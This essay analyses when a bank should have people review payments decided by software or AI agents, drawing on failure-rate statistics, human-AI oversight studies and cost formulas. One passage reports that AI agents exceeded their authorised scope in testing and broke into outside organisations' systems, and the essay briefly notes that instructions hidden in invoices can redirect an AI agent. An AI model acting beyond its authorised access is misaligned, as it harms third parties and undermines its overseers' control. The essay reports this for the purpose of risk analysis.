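The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. The cities in Waymo's data get little snow, so 271 million miles there are poor evidence about driving in a blizzard. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore describes methods for estimating separate failure rates under different conditions. A bank could keep separate records for domestic and foreign transfers, but each record would contain fewer cases and support a weaker claim. Software updates raise the same problem. If a supplier replaces the model behind a payment system after five clean years, the bank can't simply treat the old model's record as evidence about the new one.

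Fraudsters make the assumption even less safe because they choose their cases. Software might fail on only one kind of request in 100,000, but a criminal who finds that kind will send it again and again. The failure rate in ordinary business is then a poor guide to the rate under attack. If an AI agent reads invoices, criminals can also hide instructions to it in an invoice's text. Criminals deceive bank staff too, but a trick that works on one officer may not work on the next, while a trick that works on software will probably work on every copy of it.

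The third problem is that a machine can repeat one error very quickly. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to the stock market. The system ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The eighth server still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that stopped this function when it had bought or sold enough, and had not retested the function afterwards. The new code reused a signal that had once switched the function on.

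When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth switched on the old function, which kept sending orders because its check for completed orders no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the company's losses averaged about $10 million a minute.

Knight could not have detected the fault from a long clean record, because the faulty function had sat unused and so had no chance to fail. The 4 million trades all came from that one fault, so the rule of three would count them as a single failure rather than 4 million independent ones. A bank that expects one $20 million error every ten years may be able to absorb each one as it comes, but it might not survive thirty in one morning.

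Knight's staff also made mistakes. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too. The case shows that when people set up a fast machine incorrectly, the loss can grow faster than they can stop it, but it doesn't show that people are safer than machines.

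Adding a second machine as a check helps less than it might seem to. If two programs each miss one fraud in 1,000 and fail independently, they will both miss only one fraud in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for any program. A forged invoice good enough to fool one AI model is more likely than an ordinary forgery to fool another.

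The same problem arises when many banks use the same software. Thirty banks that each make 10,000 large transfers a year could together collect 300,000 cases in one year, which would take a single bank thirty years. They would have more evidence sooner, but an undiscovered flaw in the software could affect all thirty banks at once.

### Capability and reliability

People can easily mistake a machine's ability to do a hard task for an ability to do it every time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures both with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to finish a range of tasks, then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five.

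The tasks an AI can complete half the time can be much longer than those it can complete reliably. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds, though this is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong. METR's suite has only a couple of hundred tasks, so even an AI that completed all of them could still be failing more than once in every hundred. The suite is therefore too small to show that an AI meets the 99.999% success rate that the bank in the earlier example wants.

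Horizons have grown quickly since then. As of May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. Reliability is therefore improving fast too, and a bank that dismissed AI agents because of the 2025 figures would be relying on outdated evidence.

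METR's estimates are also uncertain. Its 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, and a correction to its method in March 2026 cut recent models' values by up to 20%. Most of its tasks involve software, so the estimates don't give a success rate for payments. But a bank can learn from them that a model can perform impressively on long tasks and still fail often on shorter ones.

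An AI agent can also complete its task by doing something it had no permission to do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during testing and broken into outside organisations' systems. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, including its failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

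Those tests differed greatly from routine bank work, and we can't tell from them how often a payments agent would do the same. But they show that a bank shouldn't judge an agent only by the share of payments it gets right. An agent could pay every supplier correctly and still change a customer's account details without permission, and that change wouldn't appear as an error in the bank's payment record.

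### People lack a proven record too

Defenders of automation can reply that the bank has no proof about its staff either. An officer who approves ten large transfers a day would need about 120 years to reach 300,000. The whole team would need 30 years, the same as the software, and the staff, the rules and the methods of fraud would all change in that time. If the bank required 300,000 clean transfers from everyone, neither staff nor software could approve payments.

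This reply is right about the double standard. Demanding proof only from the machine can do harm. Kalra warned that overly strict safety standards for driverless cars might prevent the widespread use that would test them properly. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the road until someone proved that they killed fewer people, the cities where Waymo operates would probably have had more serious injuries in the meantime.

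Even if we know equally little about how often a person and a software system fail, their failures may not be equally bad. Human errors usually build up more slowly. An officer who starts misreading account numbers might send ten transfers to the wrong place before the day ends, and a colleague or a customer may notice after the first. Software with the same fault could send the whole day's transfers to the wrong place within seconds. Human errors also usually vary more, because officers get tired at different times and know different suppliers. Both differences tend to limit the loss from any one cause.

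Human work is usually slow and varied, which gives some protection, but that protection can be largely lost. Officers who have had the same training may all fall for the same forged email. People working through machines can make very large mistakes very fast, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 when he accidentally sold $1.4 billion of shares.

The bank should therefore ask how often each option fails and how much it could lose before anyone noticed a fault. If software could send $200 million in the first minute, the bank has a strong reason to slow it down, even if the software is more accurate than the staff. Requiring an officer's approval would do this, but so would a fixed hourly limit on how much the software can send. The case for also requiring her approval depends on whether she would notice errors that the limit lets through.

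## Checking whether a reviewer would catch the machine's errors

A reviewer reduces harm overall only if the errors she stops would have done more harm than she does by blocking correct decisions. Suppose a bank's software gets 100 of 10,000 payments wrong. An officer reviews all 10,000 and stops 60 of the errors, but she also blocks 2% of the correct payments, or 198. If an error does ten times as much harm as blocking a correct payment, she prevents 600 units of harm and causes 198, so the bank is better off with her review.

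Now suppose the software improves and gets only 10 payments wrong. If the officer works as before, she stops 6 errors and blocks about 200 correct payments, so she prevents 60 units of harm and causes about 200. She is as good at her job as before, but the bank would now make better decisions without her review.

In general, a review improves on the machine alone if

e × c × k > (1 − e) × f,

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the reviewer's catch rate, f is the share of correct decisions she blocks, and k is the number of false stops that would do as much harm as one error. A bank can easily count how many payments an officer stops. It has more trouble finding her catch rate, because an error she approves may come to light months later or never.

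### People and AI together

Most researchers have tested whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, instead of measuring catch rates. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

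People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The gain over people alone is a reason to give officers the software, but not to have them check software that already does better without them.

The combination of people and AI did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI's 73%. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help.

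Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, a bank can't assume that an officer will correct the errors of software that outperforms her, because she may lack the skill to find them.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so more than nine in ten don't measure whether the person improved on the machine.

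AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers. Errors may remain, and the researchers call for larger independent audits. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall against the better of the two from −0.35 to −0.20.

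Both analyses pool very different experiments. In the 2024 analysis, real differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for 97.7% of the variation in results. Some participants were doctors, while others were students or people recruited online, and the researchers warn that the set-ups may not resemble real workplaces. Margondai and colleagues add that most of the AI in that analysis was older and often simple. This last objection mostly doesn't apply to the 2026 analysis. But a bank can't use either average to predict what will happen in its own payments team, so it helps to know why reviewers fail.

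### Accepting the machine's errors

Automation bias is one reason a reviewer might miss the machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a payments officer approves a forged invoice because the software rated it low-risk. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the officer blocks an honest customer because the software rated him high-risk. Earlier research has linked automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks.

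In a hiring experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes per round to pick three of five candidates to interview. In rounds with no recommendations or neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI system's recommendations favoured one of these groups, the same participants favoured that group up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, they did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

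The researchers had chosen résumés of similar quality, so participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation. The error was in the pattern of the AI's recommendations across many candidates. A loan officer who reviews refusals one at a time has the same difficulty. Each refusal may look reasonable, and she may never see enough of them together to notice that the software is treating one group worse.

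In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which an AI system was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain small enough to be chance. People had improved mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers rather than by catching its mistakes.

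This may also explain much of the gain over people working alone in the two large analyses. An officer can make far better decisions with good software than without it and still catch almost none of its errors.

### Missing errors because they are rare

A careful reviewer can also miss errors because they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. This can happen without any advice from a machine, so an officer who is properly sceptical of the software is still at risk.

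If the software gets one large transfer in 100,000 wrong, an officer who approves ten a day will see an error about once in 40 years. She may retire without seeing one, and if one does appear, she will have had no practice in recognising it.

Her experience will also teach her to ignore warning signs, just as staff learn to ignore alarms that are nearly always false. If only one in 100 payments with a given warning sign is fraudulent, she is probably right to let a $200 payment through. For a $20 million transfer, a 1% chance of fraud means an expected loss of $200,000, which justifies a phone call.

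The calculation at the start of this section therefore probably overestimated how many errors the officer would catch. It kept her catch rate at 60% as the software improved, but she will probably catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

### Rejecting decisions that were right

Reviewers can reject the machine too often as well as too rarely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for either a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Job applicants had added up numbers, and loan applicants had decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned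 more if they picked applicants who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of system it came from.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so human oversight did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, they had favoured women. They stopped doing so with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the discriminatory one. The fair system did not remove their nationality bias.

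EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short summary, reports that the professionals overseeing two AI systems were as likely to follow the fair one as the other. They followed neither closely, although this result could easily be mistaken for automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it performs better than the human alternative. The professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences.

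Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But the researchers trained both systems on the same pool of applicants and did not test them on a separate group, so the AI's advantage may be smaller with new applicants. The professionals also got no feedback on whether their choices were right. In later interviews, some asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

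### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions give better evidence about overrides because the consequences are real. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large city in the eastern US. The judges saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant, and they often overrode the recommendation.

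Some judges override because they are more lenient or stricter than the algorithm's designers, so their overrides don't show how well they predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. If the defendants the judge released did worse than that, the judge's overrides had made outcomes worse.

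By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in years of experience and political affiliation, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar kinds of defendant, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

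The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants. A payments officer who has just approved a fraudulent payment might react the same way and block honest customers for the next week.

These results depend on estimates, because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers inferred it from judges who released more people. Without that inference, the data would fit any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the study covers 62 judges, so the successful 10% were only about six people. That is enough to show that overrides can probably help, but too few to give a reliable profile of a good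 reviewer.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other settings. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of doctors' departures from a guideline on heart patients had no measurable justification. A bank that lets its officers override software should therefore track how each officer's overrides turn out. If the bail results carry over, the bank can't use seniority to tell which officers override well.

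### When reviewers do catch errors

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the children were to be the subject of another call or to be removed from their home. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

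A technical fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where the records held other values, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated what the scores should have been and looked at what the workers had done. They found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

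The workers could do this because they had evidence that did not depend on the score. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records. An officer who sees only the software's risk score and its summary of a payment has no such evidence.

The study is encouraging but limited. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it misjudged the danger to a child. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how the workers would have handled a score that was far off.

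The type of task may explain part of the difference between these workers and the bail judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that earlier studies of automation bias mostly involved diagnosis, where the answer already exists and a person could in principle find it, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly involved forecasts, where even the best method is often wrong. If this pattern holds, officers who check payments for fraud are more likely to accept too many of the machine's recommendations, because a payment is already either fraudulent or honest, and loan officers, who must forecast repayment, are more likely to reject too many. The pattern is only a tendency, since participants in the hiring experiment were making a kind of forecast and still followed the AI.

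### Dividing the cases

An institution can also give some cases to the machine and others to people, instead of having someone review every case. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis split a task between people and AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

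Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The system checked each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the system's answer. They gave the other 280 sentences to people and took the majority view. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, and people were right on 71.3%.

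Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on a much wider range of questions, including tests of general knowledge, reading and spotting deception.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Cases divided | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sentences, people without help | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | 1.6 points |
| Checking sentences, people shown evidence the AI had found | not applicable | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.6 points |
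| Wider range of questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 0.4 points |

When people had evidence from the AI to help them check sentences, they and the AI together made almost 30% fewer errors than the AI alone, which is a worthwhile gain. The evidence helped only when people saw it without the AI's verdict, because seeing the verdict with its reasoning made them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, so the result is probably slightly better than it would be on new ones. They also needed several people per sentence, whereas a bank would usually have one officer per payment.

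The gain on the wider range of questions is about four more correct answers in 952, and the study was far too small to rule out chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so dividing the questions perfectly between people and the AI could have added almost nine percentage points. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tests it was no better than chance. The people were not experts, though, and the AI was a small model from 2025, so trained staff and current software might divide the work better or worse.

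Dividing cases by confidence also means that people never see the errors the machine makes with high confidence. In the sentence-checking study, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were of this kind. A bank that sends officers only the payments its software rates with low confidence will miss any forgery good enough to get a high-confidence rating. It could also send them every very large payment, whatever the software's confidence, but it would then be relying on the officers to catch errors that are rare and well hidden.

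### Rare disasters

None of these studies tested whether a reviewer would stop a rare disaster. The AI was wrong on about 12% of the sentences and 31% of the wider questions. The hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants, and some experiments in the 2024 analysis used 15 images while others used up to 500. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would almost certainly not have appeared.

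Most of the studies also counted every error equally. Suppose software makes 21 errors in 10,000 payments. Twenty of them cost $5,000 each, and the other sends $20 million to a fraudster. An officer stops the $20 million transfer but adds 30 mistakes of her own, also at $5,000 each. She reduces the loss from $20.1 million to $250,000, but would fail in an experiment that scored her on accuracy, because the number of errors rises from 21 to 50.

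The average results therefore can't justify removing a reviewer from very large payments, or keeping her there, since nobody has shown that she would stop a fraudulent transfer. Its size might make her look harder, or she might approve it like the thousands of honest ones before it. Also, in more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An officer whose only power is to stop a payment may behave differently.

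A bank can measure an officer's catch rate much sooner than it can measure a rare error rate, because it can create the errors itself. It could put forged invoices into her queue, with safeguards so that no money leaves, and count how many she stops. If she stopped all of 30 forgeries, the bank could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that her miss rate was no more than about 10%. Thirty forgeries in a month would make her more alert, so the bank would have to spread them out among ordinary payments. Even then, it would learn only how well she catches the kinds of forgery the bank had thought of.

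## Calculating when a review is worth its cost

Once a bank has estimated what share of the machine's errors an officer catches, it can work out which payments she should check. Putting every term in dollars lets the bank include the cost of her time and give a wrong $20 million payment more weight than a wrong $200 one, which it can't do by only counting the errors she stops and the correct payments she blocks.

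Suppose the machine gets a share p of payments wrong, and each wrong payment costs L dollars. If nobody checks a payment, the expected loss is p × L. An officer who catches a share c of the errors saves p × c × L on average by reviewing it.

The review also costs something. It takes k dollars of her time, whether or not anything is wrong. She also blocks a share f of correct payments, and each false stop costs d dollars in phone calls, late fees and lost goodwill. Since a payment is correct with probability 1 − p, false stops cost (1 − p) × f × d on average. The bank should therefore review a payment when

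p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × d.

In an invented example, the machine gets 1 payment in 10,000 wrong and the officer catches 50% of the errors. Each review costs $5. She also blocks 1% of correct payments, at a cost of $20 each, which raises the average cost of a review to about $5.20. She has to do 20,000 reviews to stop one error, which costs about $104,000, so a review is worth its cost only if a wrong payment would lose more than that.

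The result depends heavily on the catch rate, which may fall when errors are rare. If she catches only 5% of errors, she needs 200,000 reviews to stop one error, and the break-even loss rises to about $1.04 million. False stops barely affect the result at $20 each, but if each one costs $2,000, perhaps because customers miss the deadline for buying a house, the break-even loss at the original catch rate rises from $104,000 to about $500,000.

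### Money that can come back

L is the amount the bank permanently loses, which may be much less than the payment. If the bank can recover 80% of a wrong payment, the break-even loss of $104,000 corresponds to a payment of about $520,000. If it can recover nothing, the break-even payment is $104,000.

Recovery rates are hard to know in advance. The FBI reports that in 2025 its process for freezing stolen money within the US handled 3,574 cases with losses of $833 million and froze $507 million, or 61%. If a bank could recover that share, its break-even payment would be about $266,000. But frozen money may not have been returned to its owner, and the figures cover only cases reported to the FBI, so the share recovered across all frauds may well be lower.

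The recovery rate also depends on the type of error. A supplier who is paid twice by mistake will usually return the extra money, while a fraudster will try to move it on before anyone notices. The bank should estimate the two rates separately, because an average would make fraud look more reversible than it is. Where the bank can usually recover the money, checking payments soon after they go out may do nearly as much good as approving them beforehand, without delaying honest customers' payments.

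### Ranking payments by risk

So far, every payment in the example has had the same chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the bank scores payments for risk, and the riskiest 1% contain 60% of the errors. About 1 in 167 of those payments is wrong, compared with about 1 in 25,000 of the rest. If the officer still catches 50% of the errors in each group, the break-even loss falls to about $1,730 for the riskiest payments and rises to about $257,000 for the others.

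For a bank that makes a million payments a year, reviewing the riskiest 1% would cost about $52,000 and stop 30 errors. Reviewing all the others would cost about $5.1 million and stop 20 more. The real difference may be larger, since officers probably catch a larger share of errors where errors are more common. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same pattern of diminishing returns mathematically, with the first cases that a system refers reducing error the most.

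A system that identifies which of its answers are doubtful can therefore require less human review than an equally accurate one that doesn't. In the medical-audit study by Chatrath and colleagues, two AI systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would have favored the first system, which needed about a third more reviews.

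Officers also have limited time. If they can do 40 reviews a day and 60 payments pass the test, the bank should choose the 40 with the largest expected savings. Limited time also affects who should review each case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that even if one fraud analyst is better than all her colleagues at everything, she should get only the hardest cases, where her colleagues are most likely to make mistakes. A method that assigns each case to the most accurate person would send her every case.

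### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Engineers have studied the same choice since they began building machines to classify things such as printed letters. The standard answer is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule for a machine that can either answer or refer a case elsewhere. If an error costs 1 and a referral costs less, the machine should refer the case when its probability of being right is no higher than 1 minus the cost of referral. For example, if a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 80%.

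The payment formula reduces to Chow's rule if the officer catches every error and never blocks a correct payment. The bank should then review a payment when p is greater than k/L. With a $5 review and a possible loss of $100,000, the machine should release a payment without review only if p is below 0.005%.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) reaches nearly the same rule for bank transfers. A bank should treat a transfer as fraudulent if the probability of fraud exceeds the handling cost divided by the amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and costs €10 to investigate. Letting it through costs €100 on average, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably honest. The rule assumes that the handling cost is the same whether or not the transfer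 is fraudulent, and that the bank loses the whole amount of any fraud it misses.

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, however well the person then decides. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces that fixed cost with the expert's own chance of error, plus any fee for consulting her. Without a fee, the machine should hand over a case when it is no more likely than the expert to be right. The payment formula follows from the same idea when errors have different costs. Releasing a payment unchecked costs p × L on average. Sending it to the officer costs k, plus p × (1 − c) × L for the errors she misses, plus (1 − p) × f × d for the correct payments she blocks. Review is cheaper when the second total is smaller, which gives the formula above.

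Mozannar and Sontag also argue that designers should train the machine and the referral rule together, rather than train the machine first and decide later what to refer. A machine that can't learn everything should concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong, and it can do this only if the two are trained together.

An AI agent could also decide when to ask for help, but current models do this badly. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer alone or give up points to consult an expert. At the largest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer given alone, yet the models still asked for help between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time.

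In a separate test, the researchers kept the models' and the expert's answers the same but let an outside rule choose between them. With one point for each correct answer, the rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well using each model's average accuracy as using the model's confidence in each answer. The test used quiz questions and mostly small models, so a payments agent might behave differently. But a bank still has good reason to put the review rule in separate software, where it can also check that the rule works.

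### Error rates that nobody knows

The bank usually doesn't know p, especially when errors are rare, but it only needs to know whether p is above or below the rate at which a review pays for itself. With the other figures from the example and no recovery, that rate is as follows.

| Possible loss | Review if the machine's error rate is above |
|---|---|
| $50 | about 1 in 5 |
| $5,000 | about 1 in 480 |
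| $100,000 | about 1 in 9,600 |
| $20 million | about 1 in 1.9 million |

No bank has evidence that its software makes fewer than one error in 1.9 million very large transfers, so on these figures a bank should review the $20 million transfer. It can safely skip reviewing the $50 payment. Uncertainty about p matters most for payments in between. After 10,000 payments without an error, for example, a cautious bank would use the upper bound for p, about 3 in 10,000, and review every payment that could lose more than about $35,000.

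Another problem is that the bank has to treat each risk score as a true probability, so about 1 in 100 of the payments scored at 1% should turn out to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. A bank could use separate thresholds for domestic and foreign payments if its scores are less reliable for one of them.

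Reviews produce evidence about p, but only for the payments that someone reviews. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, warn that a few good early results can lead a system to overestimate the machine's accuracy on one type of case. The system then stops sending those cases to people, so it gets no further reviews that could correct the estimate. They solve this by using a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so that the system sends more cases for review where it has the least evidence.

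Their model assumes that the expert is always right. If an officer catches only half of the errors and the bank counts only those, it will estimate the error rate at 1 in 20,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. The break-even loss will then appear to be $208,000, and the bank will stop reviewing payments that it should review. It can avoid this by also counting the errors that customers report later.

### Losses that could ruin the bank

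Expected loss is a poor guide when one loss could destroy the institution. Suppose one way of running payments loses $1 million every year. Another loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $80 million in the remaining year, which averages $800,000 a year. The second has the lower expected loss, but a bank with $50 million in capital would not survive the bad year.

Such a bank should first limit its worst losses, then minimise its average costs within that limit. It can do this with the method Chatrath and colleagues propose, which looks for the cheapest form of oversight that meets a reliability target. The user can add a cap on a measure such as conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. The hard part is estimating those outcomes, since the bank's own records may not contain any.

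The formula also treats each payment separately, so it doesn't account for faults that affect many payments at once. If software sends 10,000 payments of $5,000 to the wrong accounts, the bank loses $50 million, though in the example no single payment was large enough to justify a review. The bank could treat the batch as one decision, and even a $500 check of its total and list of recipients would then be cheap compared with the possible loss.

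Errors can also spread when an AI agent builds on its own earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm per action is above the cost of a review, and nothing when it is below. If they do spread, the best policy may be to review only some of the actions. In one example, the harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, but the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. That share depends on how fast errors spread, which a bank would have to measure for its own agent.

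### Losses that fall on other people

A bank that counts only its own losses will review too few payments. Suppose it refunds a fifth of any wrong payment and the customer bears the rest. The bank's break-even payment is then $520,000, the same as when it could recover 80%, although here nobody recovers any money. Including the customer's loss brings the break-even payment back down to $104,000, so the bank will skip reviews it should make of payments between $104,000 and $520,000.

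The same neglect can make a bank block too many honest payments. Höppner and colleagues count the cost of investigating a transfer and contacting the customer, but their basic rule leaves out the customer's inconvenience, though they note that a bank could add it. A bank that leaves it out will see little reason to avoid false stops, because much of the harm falls on customers. A regulator, or a bank that takes its duty to customers seriously, should include everyone's losses in L and d.

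### Delay that does harm

The formula includes the cost of blocking a correct payment but not the cost of delaying the payments that the officer approves. If the average delay costs $50, each review costs about $55 and the break-even loss rises to about $1.1 million.

Some delay costs grow with the size of the payment. If late payment costs customers 5% a year in interest, holding a $20 million transfer overnight costs about $2,740. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a review that catches half of errors saves only $1,000 on average. Both figures rise in proportion to the amount, so at that error rate an overnight review would not be worth its cost for a transfer of any size. A review within an hour would cost about $114 in interest, and the $20 million transfer would be well worth checking. The bank might therefore gain more from reviewing payments faster than from changing which ones it reviews.

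The cost of delay changes during the day with the length of the queue. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the system refers a case only if the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of a review, including the extra waiting it causes for others. A longer queue therefore lowers the confidence required for the system to act alone. Suppose a payment joins a queue behind ten others, and each of the eleven reviews, including its own, adds $1 to the cost of waiting. This $11 raises the break-even loss from $104,000 to about $324,000.

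Releasing payments without review when the queue is long is sensible if the payments are routine, but criminals could exploit it by flooding the queue with suspicious small payments before sending a large one. The bank could prevent this by reviewing the payments with the largest expected losses first and never releasing them just because the queue is long.

### Why a fixed money threshold is crude

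Many rules for AI agents use a spending limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person when its chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost is above a set amount. Such a rule is easy to follow, but because it treats each condition separately, it requires approval for an irreversible $2 purchase and not for a doubtful payment that narrowly avoids meeting any of the conditions.

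Suppose the bank reviews every payment above $104,000 and no others. It will release an $80,000 payment from the riskiest 1% without review, although a $5.20 review would save $240 on average. It will also review a $200,000 payment from the other 99%, even though that review saves only about $4. Criminals who learn the limit can keep each payment just below it.

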